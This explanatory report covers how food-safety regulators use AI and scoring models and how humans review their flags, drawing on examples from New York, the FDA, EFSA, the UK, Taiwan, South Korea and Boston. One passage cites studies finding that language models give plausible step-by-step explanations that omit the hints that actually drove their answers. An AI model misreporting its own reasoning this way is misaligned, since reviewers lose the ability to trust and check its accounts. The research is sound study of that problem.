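False alarms are a bigger problem than opacity, and reliable public figures on them are hard to find. Local announcements tend to give the number of alerts or corrected violations, but these figures are of little use without the number of alerts that officials checked and rejected.

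A rough calculation suggests why the missing figure matters. A camera that checks one image every ten seconds for ten hours produces 3,600 images a day. If the software wrongly flags one image in a thousand, each kitchen generates an average of 3.6 false alarms a day, and a city with 2,000 such kitchens would have 7,200. If each takes 20 seconds to review, officials would spend a combined 40 hours a day reviewing false alarms, and they would probably start dismissing alerts without checking them.

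Developers can reduce the load by requiring a violation to last for several images. This removes momentary errors, but it also removes real violations that are brief, such as a cook wiping a knife on his apron. It does little against persistent errors, such as the software never recognising a pale hairnet as a hat.

Much of what makes people ill is also invisible to these cameras. For example, they can record that a cook wore gloves while handling chicken, but not that the chicken had been at the wrong temperature since morning.

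### Food poisoning in online reviews

Since 2012, New York City's health department has used software to search Yelp restaurant reviews. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases of Foodborne Illness* (Harrison et al., 2014) describes the first nine months of this work.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviews the software screened | about 294,000 |
| Reviews it flagged for an epidemiologist | 893 |
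| Flagged reviews consistent with foodborne illness | 499 |
| Of these, illnesses within four weeks of the review, or with no date | 468 |
| Reviews that needed further investigation | 129 |
| Reviewers whom staff interviewed by telephone | 27 |
| Outbreaks that staff found | 3, with 16 illnesses |

The epidemiologist rejected 394 of the 893 flags, or 44 percent. Reading them took little effort. Only 3 percent of the 468 illnesses had also reached the department through its telephone and online complaint systems. Inspectors then found several food-handling violations at each of the three restaurants. Human review is most effective in cases like this because the reader can understand the whole input and judge it independently of the model.

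Highlighted words help such a reader to skim. For a simple text classifier, the software can show the words with the largest weights. For a complex one, it can delete each word in turn and measure how far the output falls, much as with the covered patches. The result can mislead when meaning depends on a longer phrase. In "my husband had been sick all week but loved the soup", the software would highlight "sick" even though the soup didn't cause the illness.

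*Discovering foodborne illness in online restaurant reviews* (Effland et al., 2018), a study of the same New York system, found this weakness. The best classifier in the study, a logistic regression, reached an F1 score of 0.87 for recognising that someone had fallen ill and 0.66 for recognising that several people had. Most of its errors came from phrases too long for it to take into account. By then, the system had helped the department identify 8,523 complaints and ten outbreaks.

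They also dealt with a problem that most authorities ignore. Epidemiologists had labelled 13,526 reviews, but an earlier classifier had selected all of them, so the labels contained no information about the kinds of review it had rejected. The researchers added a sample of those other reviews and adjusted the training for the difference. This is the selective labels problem again, but it is unusually easy to repair here because unflagged reviews remain on the website, whereas an inspector can't go back and see a kitchen as it was last month.

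No classifier can fix certain other gaps. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) compares Yelp reviews with New York inspections and finds that the reviews are informative about things diners notice, such as pests and food temperature, but much less informative about workers' hygiene or the upkeep of the premises. Only 61 percent of inspected restaurants had Yelp reviews, and those that did were more often in Manhattan.

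The study also gives examples of words worth highlighting. "Roach" predicted violations involving cockroaches, and "nauseous" predicted food at unsafe temperatures. Generally negative words can also predict bad inspections, but they may reflect a diner's anger at the waiter, so the researchers built their signals to be independent of such words. An inspectorate that wants explanations an officer can act on might do the same, even if its predictions become somewhat less accurate.

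### When a test can replace an explanation

In each of these uses, someone can check a flag without knowing how the model produced it. The veterinarian cuts into the organ, the official watches the clip and the epidemiologist calls the diner. If a hyperspectral camera flags a batch of maize for aflatoxin, a laboratory can measure the aflatoxin. A positive result would justify rejecting the maize even if the camera had flagged it by chance. A producer can also dispute a measurement more easily than a heat map, because another laboratory can repeat the test.

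This is a strong argument against demanding explanations everywhere, but it holds only if the test is independent of the model, quick enough that the goods don't spoil while they are held, and done on the right material. Aflatoxin is often concentrated in a few kernels, so a clean sample doesn't prove that the camera was wrong about the batch. Sometimes nothing is left to test. By the time a diner's review appears, the restaurant has usually served or thrown away the rest of the food.

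The larger limit of confirmatory tests is that they check the model's decisions only on the items someone tests. In the abattoir example, veterinarians who examine the 150 flagged carcasses will find that 80 flags were right and 70 were wrong. The other 20 lesions are among the 9,850 carcasses that the camera passed. If a veterinarian re-examines 500 of those at random, she will find one of the 20 on average, and more than a third of the time she will find none. She would need a much larger sample, or small samples from many shifts, to estimate reliably how often the camera misses a lesion.

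Explanations don't solve this problem either. A reviewer could in principle study the heat map of each unflagged carcass, but studying all 9,850 would take longer than inspecting the carcasses directly.

Imports have the same gap on a far larger scale. For the 2025 financial year, FDA (2026) reports nearly 75 million import lines, each a product entry in a shipment, and just over 25,000 samples, across all the products the agency regulates. Even if every sample had come from an import, that would be about one for every 3,000 lines. Almost all lines therefore have no laboratory result to compare with a model's prediction.

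### What does the FDA's assistant do?

In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, built on large language models. The FDA's launch announcement says staff were already using it to "identify high-priority inspection targets", but doesn't describe a method or mention food. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), published the same day, reported that this use would begin soon, and that the FDA had not specified the kind of inspection. An agency leader quoted in RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* spoke only of using "AI" to find high-yield targets, which could also refer to the older import models.

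The most informative source is a privacy assessment from that September (FDA, 2025). According to the assessment, Elsa had no access to the agency's internal databases. Staff chose which documents to give it, and authorised staff made all decisions. Elsa ran on versions of two commercial language models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and used Titan Embeddings, a tool for matching texts.

Elsa therefore can't have ranked the country's food facilities from the FDA's own records at that time. A staff member could have uploaded some inspection reports and asked which firms looked worst, but the answer would have covered only the firms in those reports. The assessment also states that the system keeps prompts, uploaded text and answers, so an auditor might be able to reconstruct such a request later.

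This changed in part in May 2026, when the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began to connect it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data sources. The FDA announcement describes these as application and submission data and doesn't mention inspection or import records. The FDA also claims that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Experts can check what goes into a language model and what staff do with the answer, but it is hard to see how they could verify the analysis in between. The agency gives no figures on how often experts reject what Elsa produces.

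Steven Musser, the FDA's associate commissioner for human foods, was more cautious at a conference. He said he didn't yet see how inspectors would use AI during an inspection, because they would struggle to take in the information while doing the work. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*, reports that he saw more promise in using it to spot unusual import patterns and fraud. *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that this use now includes predicting which seafood shipments break the law.

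*Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, covers the same event and says the FDA's main aim for AI is to cut the time staff spend on administrative work. It also says the agency uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for one-day inspections. BioSpace's *FDA pilots AI-informed one-day facility inspections* reports that facilities involved with biologics, medical products and clinical research are eligible. Neither account mentions food facilities in the pilot or names Elsa as the tool.

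A model that labels a site low-risk can cause inspectors to miss a violation. The pilot tests low scores with short visits, which other targeting systems rarely do. Inspectors had made 46 of these visits by the time of the announcement. Most confirmed that the site was compliant, and inspectors stayed longer when they found something significant.

### Invented references and written reasons

Seven weeks after the launch, CNN reported on interviews with six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, some found Elsa helpful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* adds that Elsa also misrepresented real studies, and quotes an employee as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

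Three people are too few to establish an error rate, and the reports mainly concern drug review, not food inspections. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) had already reported that some staff thought Elsa was accurate while others had seen it give wrong answers. Use has grown since then. Food Safety Magazine cites the FDA's own figure that more than 70 percent of staff use Elsa, all voluntarily.

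The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa, like any other language model, could invent things, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. But in an interview quoted in PharmaLex's *What Project Elsa means for the FDA’s approach to AI*, he argued that it "can't hallucinate" when it has to cite documents from a library.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a library of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes an answer with references to them. This makes an invented document much less likely and easy to detect, but the model can still cite a real inspection report for something the report doesn't say.

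A language model asked why it gave an answer will produce reasons, usually fluent ones. It generates them the same way as the answer, one piece of likely text at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe the calculation behind the answer.

Researchers have tested whether a language model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by planting hints in the question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues, such as a remark that the user believed a certain answer to be right. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The models' step-by-step explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the cue. Later models that reason at length before answering do somewhat better. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found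 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and current ones may mention hints more often, but an inspectorate would need to test that.

Suppose an officer uploads reports on 30 food factories to an AI assistant, and it puts one factory first "because of two recalls". The recalls may be real, but the factory may also be first because its report was at the top of the upload. The officer can shuffle the reports and ask again. If another factory now comes first, the recalls weren't the whole reason. Skadden reports that Musser gave a related warning at the conference, that AI answers can vary from one query to the next.

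Checking the sources is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model explaining its own reasoning accurately. If the recall notices exist and concern the right factory, the officer has grounds for a visit regardless of how the model reached its answer. In this respect the source is like a laboratory result, and it has the same limits.

| What the reviewer checks | What this can reveal |
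|---|---|
| Whether the cited document exists | An invented reference |
| Whether the passage supports the statement | A misrepresented finding |
| How good the cited study or record is | Weak evidence presented as strong |
| What a separate search finds | Documents the answer left out |

The first two checks take minutes, and a clerk could do them. The third needs a specialist. Musser's example was an AI tool that reports 100 papers finding a substance dangerous and three finding it safe, without considering which studies were better. All 103 references could be genuine, and the three could still be right. People are most likely to skip the fourth check, because an answer gives no sign of what is missing from it.

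### Screening scientific papers at EFSA

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, has tried using AI to screen the titles and abstracts of many papers and discard the irrelevant ones before its scientists assess a risk. Omissions matter a great deal in this task. EFSA wants "human-centric" AI for managing evidence by 2027, and it says in a note to its management board that it aims to avoid the "black box" problem.

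*Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2026) looked for new evidence on gene-edited organisms. An AI and a human each reviewed titles and abstracts, and a second human settled their disagreements. EFSA calls the trial successful and the rate of disagreement low.

The previous scan, *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2025), screened more than 1,300 studies for each question. If few of them were relevant, a low rate of disagreement could hide missed papers, much as the abattoir camera's high agreement hid missed lesions. EFSA needs to know the AI's sensitivity, the share of relevant papers that it keeps. In slides on its AI work, EFSA reports "savings of 50%" from an abstract-screening tool, but saved effort doesn't measure sensitivity either.

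Evidence from elsewhere suggests that large language models screen literature well, but not quite well enough to work alone. Jakovljevic, Simniceanu and colleagues found several approaches with a sensitivity above 95 percent, but none that consistently reached 99 percent (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*).

At 95 percent sensitivity, an AI reviewer working alone would discard one relevant paper in 20. If a human reviewer with the same sensitivity also reads every abstract, and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will miss only one in 400. In practice, a vague abstract is likely to mislead both of them, so the true figure will be worse. The third reviewer can't help with those papers, because the other two agreed to discard them. EFSA concluded from its scan that the literature contained no new hazards, but a single missed paper could overturn that conclusion.

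## Where does expert review sit in the workflow?

In EFSA's trial, a person read every abstract that the AI processed. Few inspectorates have enough staff for that. The rest assign people to some decisions and leave others to the software, so a person may review only some of the decisions made with the same tool.

A simple way to compare these arrangements is by what happens if the reviewer does nothing, perhaps because she is short of time or trusts the model.

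| If the reviewer does nothing | What follows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The score has no effect | Officers choose what to check as they did before | The UK's hygiene-rating tool; the FDA's machine-learning models for imports |
| The score takes effect | The model's choice of what to sample or hold stands | Taiwan's border model; shipments that the FDA's screening system refers to a reviewer |
| The goods enter the country | Nobody has looked at the decision to release them | Automatic release in the United States and South Korea |

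An inattentive reviewer in the first arrangement only loses the benefit of the tool, while one in the second leaves the tool's errors uncorrected. The third arrangement may have no reviewer.

Practice can differ from the formal guidance. An officer who copies the model's ranking into her plan every month has turned the first arrangement into the second.

### A predicted rating before the first visit

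Councils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland inspect food businesses and rate their hygiene from 0 to 5. During the pandemic, they moved food officers to Covid-19 work while new businesses kept registering, and the number awaiting a first inspection grew. The FSA hired Cognizant, a technology company, to build a model that would predict these businesses' ratings, so that councils could inspect those with the lowest predicted ratings first.

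The tool's official transparency record, the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, describes a LightGBM model, the same kind of decision-tree software that the FDA uses for imports. The model used about 120 variables from the agency's own ratings data, the 2011 census and the mapping company HERE. These variables covered each business's type, size, address and opening hours, the average rating in its council's area, and the people who lived nearby. The census data were eleven years old when the pilot began in April 2022.

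A restaurant that nobody has inspected has no record of violations, so the model's prediction relied largely on the restaurant's type and surroundings. The FSA expected officers to combine the prediction with their local knowledge, but an officer may also know very little about a business that has just opened.

Officers used a web application that showed the businesses in their own area as a table, a map or a downloadable file. For each business, they saw:

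- its name, type and postcode
- whether the model expected it to comply
- its predicted rating, from 0 to 5
- the probability that it would comply

This list gives no reasons for the predicted ratings. The Food Standards Agency (FSA) had explanation tools, but they were for the developers. Its June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, describes checking which inputs mattered in every version of the model, both overall and for individual predictions. The developers could therefore investigate why a new takeaway had a predicted rating of 2, but the officer deciding whether to visit it saw only the rating and the probability.

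The officer had full authority to disagree with the tool. Councils used it voluntarily, the FSA told them never to rely on it alone, and their inspection plans stayed the same until an officer changed them. She also had no container waiting at a port while she decided. Her difficulty was knowing when to disagree. A low prediction might come from the type of food, the opening hours or the neighbourhood, and she could reasonably have given these factors very different weight.

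The Food Standards Agency named two risks: automation bias, where officers trust the system too much, and officers distrusting it too much. Jesse Williams, who ran the rating scheme, described another in Government Transformation's *How AI can help local authorities prioritise food inspections*. An inspector who has seen a low predicted rating may look at the kitchen differently and give it a low rating partly because of the prediction, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Chicago avoids this by not showing inspectors the scores.

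The FSA addressed over-reliance mainly through written guidance. Officers received a user guide with answers to common questions and an instruction not to use the prediction as their only indicator. The FSA neither provided nor required training. The developers also carried out impact assessments and used fairness tools, which could improve the model but not an officer's judgement of a particular prediction. Guidance alone was probably a weak remedy, because people who trust a machine too much don't usually realise it.

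The pilot was also poorly suited to showing whether the remedy worked. The FSA planned to collect feedback on the time officers saved and on the tool's usefulness, design and guidance. It also planned to count users and measure the time they spent. Its published plan doesn't mention recording how often officers departed from the model's order, or whether inspection results showed they were right to do so.

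### Why did the FSA drop the tool?

The Food Standards Agency said in its 2023 case study that it had decided not to put the tool into live use "owing to multiple reasons and competing priorities". The fullest public account is a personal blog post, *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned*, which draws on documents released under freedom of information law. According to the post, 15 councils took part in a six-week pilot that cost £100,000, and many councils found their own ways to deal with the backlog.

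The post also reports that the agency had "ethical concerns" that data on demographics and types of food could bias the predictions for certain businesses. The inputs included the country of birth, language and disability rate of people in the area, and apparently whether an outlet was Chinese, Asian, Middle Eastern or Indian.

These concerns are hard to reconcile with the case study's claim that always involving a human expert safeguards against "any potential bias or inaccuracies". An officer had the authority to act, but she could not correct for the effect of foreign-born residents on a score unless she knew that they had affected it. Her visit would eventually correct an unfairly low prediction. If the prediction was unfairly high, the business's customers would wait longer for an inspection.

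The version of the transparency record on the government's website is dated 29 February 2024, eight months after the agency announced that it would not use the tool, but still describes the tool as entering its test phase.

### Which imports does no FDA reviewer see?

A council can work through a backlog without a model, but the FDA has too many imports to review each one by hand. It handled 75 million import lines in 2025, up from 58 million in 2024, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Reviews ImportShield Program as Processing Gains Boost Import Oversight* (2026).

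The FDA screens import lines electronically with PREDICT, short for Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting. PREDICT calculates a risk score from rules that people have written. For example, a rule might raise the score if an earlier sample from the same factory failed. FDA's *Predictive Risk-based Evaluation for Dynamic Import Compliance Targeting* (2014), a slide presentation, sets out the steps:

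1. The importer's agent submits the details of each line.
2. PREDICT scores the line and looks up details such as the factory's registration in FDA databases.
3. If the risk is low and the checks succeed, the agent receives a "May Proceed" message automatically.
4. Otherwise, the line goes to an entry reviewer, who sees the score and the reasons for it.
5. The reviewer can let the line proceed, ask for documents, order an examination or a sample, or have the goods detained without an examination.
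6. If an examination or sample reveals a problem, a compliance officer decides what to do with the goods.

PREDICT therefore combines two of the arrangements. Step 3 involves no reviewer. In step 4, a line cannot proceed until a reviewer allows it, so inaction delays the importer but keeps the food off the market.

The reviewer gets more help than the British officers did. A PREDICT score comes from rules, so the reason for it can be a specific rule, such as one about failed samples, and she can check the file to see whether it applies. Missing or inaccurate data also raise the scores of an importer's later shipments, so an agent's careless paperwork can make safe goods look risky. A reviewer who sees the reason can recognise this kind of false alarm and ask for better documents before sending anyone to open the container.

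The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the system in *Imported Food Safety* (2016). In data from 2012 to 2014, it found that food with higher scores was more likely to be physically examined and more likely to be in violation. This is good evidence that the scores help predict violations. But the GAO had violation data only for food the FDA examined, which was about 1 percent of imported food and concentrated among high scores.

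Automatic release grew from 26 percent of entries in 2014 to 62 percent of lines in 2016, after the customs service introduced a new computer system, according to GAO's later follow-up on its recommendations. By 2016, most lines entered the country without an entry reviewer seeing either the score or the reasons.

For these lines, human judgement comes in earlier, when FDA staff write the rules. A mistake in a rule affects every line it applies to, so each rule matters much more than any one reviewer's decision. In 2013, an internal evaluation of PREDICT recommended a system for testing rules, but the FDA was still developing one in August 2017. The agency also never fully carried out GAO's recommendation to document how it finds outside information, such as news reports, for use in PREDICT. Without that documentation, it is hard to know which warnings the scores leave out.

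### How long does a reviewer have?

In August 2025, the FDA's ImportShield program merged the five regional teams that review the remaining lines into one national operation. FDA's *Entry Review* describes expert teams that work across the country, whereas each port previously handled certain reviews separately. A seafood specialist can now review seafood for every port, although she may be far from the container.

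The FDA reports that the program increased processing speed by 66 percent in its first four months. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce, it also reduced staff hours by 20 percent, or 3,388 hours a month. If both of those figures are right, reviewers now work about 13,550 hours a month. If 62 percent of lines still received automatic release, as in 2016, reviewers would have roughly 2.4 million lines to review each month and about 20 seconds for each.

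This estimate is rough because the share of automatic releases may well have risen since 2016 and the staff hours may not cover all manual review. If automatic release had reached 90 percent, reviewers would have a little under 80 seconds per line. Under either estimate, they have enough time to read a score and a short list of reasons, but hardly enough to investigate whether the reasons are right.

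In an earlier pilot in 2022, the national teams processed entries 70 percent faster and identified 36 percent more high-risk products for further testing. The second figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the teams found more violations. The FDA planned to replace its review platform in March 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *FDA Updating Import Operations*, so reviewers may no longer see what the 2014 slides describe.

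Hasty review can also affect later models. FDA's *Preliminary Results from the Final Admissibility Model* describes a plan for 26 models that would use regulatory officers' final decisions to learn which lines are in violation. The first ones covered dietary supplements, medical devices and cosmetics, and trained on 36 months of decisions. If an officer releases a contaminated supplement after a quick look, the model will treat it as an example of a compliant product. Chicago's model had a similar problem because it learned the inspectors' habits along with the condition of the kitchens.

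### The seafood pilots

The FDA first tested machine learning at the border on seafood, because the United States imports more than 90 percent of the seafood it eats. It began with a desk study in 2019. FDA's *Import Screening Pilot Unleashes the Power of Data and Leverages Artificial Intelligence* reports that the approach could "almost triple" the likelihood of identifying a shipment of concern.

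A field trial followed at all 328 ports of entry from February to July 2021. The model analysed each seafood entry and sent the entry reviewer a recommendation on whether to sample it. The reviewer made the decision, so the recommendation had no effect if she ignored it.

When the trial began, the FDA promised to communicate the findings (FDA, 2021). Eighteen months later, it called the trial successful, but the only result it reported was that the model returned its recommendations within seconds (FDA, 2022). The 2022 announcement doesn't give figures for how often reviewers followed the recommendations or how often the samples they took showed a violation. These announcements therefore don't show whether the tripling in the desk study also occurred in the field.

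The third phase, which began in August 2022, tested models the FDA had built itself, with added data on shrimp contaminated by drugs from fish farms. The agency's later import models also only advise port staff. According to van Meer and colleagues, FDA employees can set the threshold for a flag by hand, so they decide in advance how many shipments their colleagues will need to consider.

In the FDA's account for the FAO report, the models flag about 8 percent of import lines. If that rate and the agency's overall rate of one sample per 3,000 lines both applied to food, the models would flag about 240 lines for each sample taken. Port staff would have to leave nearly all the flagged lines unsampled, whatever they thought of the model, so choosing well among them would matter more than deciding whether to accept a particular flag.

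### Taiwan lets the model choose the samples

Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration replaced random sampling with selection by a model for part of its food imports. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two versions of the model in *EL V.2 Model for Predicting Food Safety Risks at Taiwan Border*. The first went into use on 8 April 2020, and the second replaced it on 3 August. The published results cover one category of food, which accounted for 27,074 of the roughly 723,000 batches that importers declared in 2022.

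The second version consists of seven models that vote. They use 68 inputs, including the country of production, the type of product and whether the importer has an unusually high violation rate. If at least four vote for sampling, the batch goes on the list, and a laboratory tests it for hazards such as pesticides or heavy metals.

The models have one minute to return a decision. In about one case in a thousand they take longer, and the system automatically switches to random selection so that goods don't pile up at the border. Wu and colleagues describe no step at which an inspector must confirm the choice or explain a departure from it. They claim that the model relieves pressure on inspectors and addresses importers' doubts about human decisions. Importers may find it easier to accept sampling if no official singled them out. But leaving officials out of the choice also makes it harder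 for them to stop a selection that looks wrong.

The researchers left out deep learning because it is hard to interpret. But a vote among seven models, each combining many smaller models, doesn't give an inspector an obvious reason either. Taiwanese law also prevented the researchers from publishing details of the risk factors, so an outsider can't reconstruct a vote.

The results before and after the change are unusually complete. The table separates the samples the model chose from the others. Wu and colleagues don't separate them, but their counts make it possible.

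| Year | Samples the model chose | In violation | Other samples | In violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | | 3,157 | 66 (2.1%) |
| 2020 | 745 | 38 (5.1%) | 884 | 23 (2.6%) |
| 2021 | 1,478 | 84 (5.7%) | 685 | 6 (0.9%) |
| 2022 | 1,754 | 77 (4.4%) | 1,198 | 12 (1.0%) |

Wu and colleagues report a hit rate, the share of samples in violation, of 6.36 percent for 2021, but their own counts (84 out of 1,478) give 5.7 percent. The error doesn't change the conclusion. In 2022, the inspectorate found a third more violations than in 2019 with slightly fewer tests (89 from 2,952 samples, compared with 66 from 3,157).

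Some of the increase may have other causes. The researchers mention that the pandemic changed where imports came from and that some inspection standards changed. But the model's choices also did much better than the other samples taken in the same year, which is hard to attribute to the pandemic.

The model performed less well in use than in testing. On the 2019 test records, 16.35 percent of the batches it chose were in violation. Wu and colleagues call this 7.82 times better than random sampling, but their baseline is the 2.09 percent violation rate in that year's general sampling. In the test records, 163 of 4,154 batches (3.9 percent) were in violation, so the model did about four times better than chance.

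The system reserves 2 percent of batches for random sampling, which gives some indication of what the model misses. In 2022, 12 of the 1,198 other samples, or about 1 percent, were in violation. If those samples were typical of the batches that the model did not choose, around 240 of the 24,122 batches that nobody sampled would also have been in violation, and the inspectorate would have caught little more than a quarter of all violations. Because this estimate rests on only 12 violations, the number missed could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large. The FDA's published figures do not allow even this rough an estimate.

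After one failed test, the inspectorate samples 20 to 50 percent of further batches of the same product from the same origin and importer, and after a second it tests every batch. A missed violation therefore also spares the importer these closer checks.

### South Korea approves some imports without an official

In South Korea, all food imports undergo a document review. Inspectors used to check every importer's declaration during office hours, which took a day on average. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's SAFE-i24 system now does this for some goods in less than five minutes, at any time of day, according to *SAFE-i24, Automated Inspection at the Border*, an entry in the OECD's collection of public-sector innovations.

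SAFE-i24 checks about 270 items using fixed rules. Asia Business Daily's *MFDS Automates Imported Food Document Review Digitally* gives prohibited ingredients and past violations as examples. If every item is in order, the system issues the import certificate without an official's approval. NutraIngredients-Asia's *Cost savings?* (2024) reports that only low-risk foods that an importer brings in repeatedly qualify, and only when they aren't due for an on-site check or random sample test.

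The ministry had to change the law before it could automate approvals. It started with food additives in 2023 and opened the system to all types of imported food in May 2024. That year, 80,158 of 573,937 document reviews, or 14 percent, ended in automatic approval, and the ministry expected about 120,000 automatic approvals in 2025. It describes the system as the first at a Korean government agency to fully automate an administrative decision.

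There is no hit rate to compare before and after. The closest figure is the non-compliance rate in document reviews, 0.002 percent according to the OECD entry. At the 2024 volume, that would be about 11 declarations a year, with fewer than two among the automatic approvals. Inspectors reviewing these documents would almost never have found non-compliance, which is a good argument for giving them other work.

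But the rate covers only documents, so it doesn't show how much of the food was safe. A consignment of frozen berries with norovirus can have perfect documents. The ministry's case is strongest if inspectors spend the time they save on samples and site visits, as it intends. Comparing the number of violations found by those checks before and after 2023 would show whether this happened.

The system automates only approvals, so importers have very little reason to object to it. About 95 percent of the importers the ministry surveyed considered it a substantial benefit. The main human check on the automatic approvals comes after the goods have cleared, when the National Food Safety Information Service, a public body, reviews whether the approvals were appropriate.

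South Korea is also developing models to identify risky imports. Creatrip's *Korea to Auto-Block High-Risk Imported Foods with AI Screening*, an article on a travel website, describes one for processed foods such as flour, nut products and fish paste. The model learns from past violations, ingredients, and overseas weather and water quality. Shin & Kim's *공공 인공지능 전환(AX) 본격화* (2026), a law firm note, reports that a separate project to build an AI tool for import inspections runs until December 2026 and that the government demonstrated the tool in May. These models could partly make up for the loss of human review, provided they also cover goods that qualify for automatic approval.

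### What reviewing the flags can and can't fix

Authorities usually assign reviewers to the cases a model has flagged, because violations are more concentrated there. In the Taiwanese test, the model flagged 318 of the 4,154 batches, and 52 of those were in violation, or about one in six. The other 3,836 batches contained 111 violations, or about one in 35, and a reviewer who checked them all might still miss violations that the documents don't reveal.

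Suppose Taiwan added a skilled reviewer who dismissed nine in ten false alarms and mistakenly dismissed one in ten real violations.

| | Model alone | Model and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Batches to sample | 318 | 74 |
| Violations found | 52 | 47 |
| False alarms sampled | 266 | 27 |
| Hit rate | 16% | 64% |
| Missed violations | 111 | 116 |

The reviewer quadrupled the hit rate and spared 239 importers an unnecessary test, but the inspectorate found five fewer violations. Even a perfect reviewer would not have caught the 111 violations the model missed, because the reviewer sees only the flagged batches.

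Her work could still make food safer if the inspectorate tested other batches with the 244 samples she saved. Sampling at random from the batches that the model didn't flag would find about seven more violations, for a total of 54. Choosing the batches with the next-highest scores would probably find more. If the inspectorate took fewer samples instead, importers would get all the benefit of her review, and consumers would be slightly worse off than with the model alone.

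## Do inspectors improve on the model when they overrule it?

The hypothetical reviewer at Taiwan's border could only remove batches from the model's list. An officer who plans restaurant visits can usually add businesses too, so her overrides could catch violations the model missed as well as correct false alarms. They will do so only if the businesses she adds turn out to be worse than the ones she drops. Field trials in Boston and Hangzhou give some idea of what officials do when they are free to depart from a model's advice.

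### What an override has to beat

In the district with 1,000 businesses, 30 percent of the 200 on the model's list are in violation, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. Suppose an officer drops 20 average businesses from the list and replaces them with 20 picked at random from the rest. She loses about six violators and gains one, so the district finds 55 violators instead of 60.

A swap helps only if

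P(violation | added business, what she knows) > P(violation | dropped business, what she knows)

An authority that cares about severity would multiply each side by the harm it expects from the violation.

This test is hard to meet. The odds of a violation are 1:19 for an average business off the list and 3:7 for an average one on it, about eight times as high. If the officer knows something only about the business she adds, that fact has to be more than eight times as common among violators as among compliant businesses. A customer's photograph of a rat in the kitchen might be strong enough evidence, but a general belief that seafood restaurants are dirty is not. If she also knows something favorable about the business she drops, such as that it has a new refrigerator, the two facts are enough if each shifts the odds about threefold.

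The fact also has to be missing from the model's inputs. An officer who adds a butcher to the inspection list because of the butcher's past violations counts them twice, since the butcher's score already includes them.

Swaps near the cut-off are cheaper. The 200th and 201st businesses have almost the same risk, so even weak evidence can justify exchanging them.

Recent information is what a model most often lacks. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026), a preprint, describes a restaurant that passes an inspection in July and has a severe rodent infestation by September. If the authority recalculates its scores only at fixed intervals, the restaurant's score stays the same until the next run. An officer who hears about the rodents can go at once. The preprint proposes updating the score whenever a relevant customer review appears, which would remove part of the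 officer's advantage.

### Boston compares three lists

Boston obtained one of its algorithms through a public competition, which Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2016) describe in *Crowdsourcing City Government*. More than 700 people signed up, and 23 submitted final algorithms. Entrants had twelve weeks to predict violations from almost 35,000 past inspections and the restaurants' Yelp pages. The organisers then compared the predictions with the results of 364 inspections over the next six weeks.

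The researchers counted a minor violation as one point, a major one as two and a severe one as five. The city's inspectors had found violations worth 3,604 points. The researchers estimated that inspecting 364 restaurants chosen by the winning algorithm would have found 5,406 points, or 50 percent more, and that the runner-up's choices would have found 32 percent more. Both estimates include restaurants that nobody inspected during those weeks, so the city needed a field trial to find out whether the gain was real.

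Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) report that trial in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, without naming the city. An earlier version, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues' *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies the city as Boston. The detailed figures below come from a draft of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* that Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues labelled preliminary.

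The department wanted its 20 to 30 inspectors to visit every restaurant in their wards at least twice a year, but they managed this for only 40 percent. For four periods of about two weeks in February and March 2016, it drew up three rankings for each ward:

- the inspector's own, in the order she intended to visit
- a simple one, by the average number of violations at past inspections
- a complex one, from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, trained on past inspections and Yelp data

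The city took the complex ranking from the competition's runner-up because it thought that entry would be easier to run than the winner. Staff combined the top restaurants from all three rankings into one shuffled list for each inspector and asked the inspector to work down it. The trial excluded complaints, repeat inspections and places such as hospitals.

The table covers the restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

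| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| The simple algorithm only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| The complex algorithm only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| Two or all three methods | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Restaurants picked only by an algorithm had well over 50 percent more violation points than those picked only by inspectors, but inspectors were half as likely to visit them. In the 2019 version, which counts the restaurants slightly differently, inspectors visited 61 percent of their own picks and 31 to 32 percent of the algorithms' picks.

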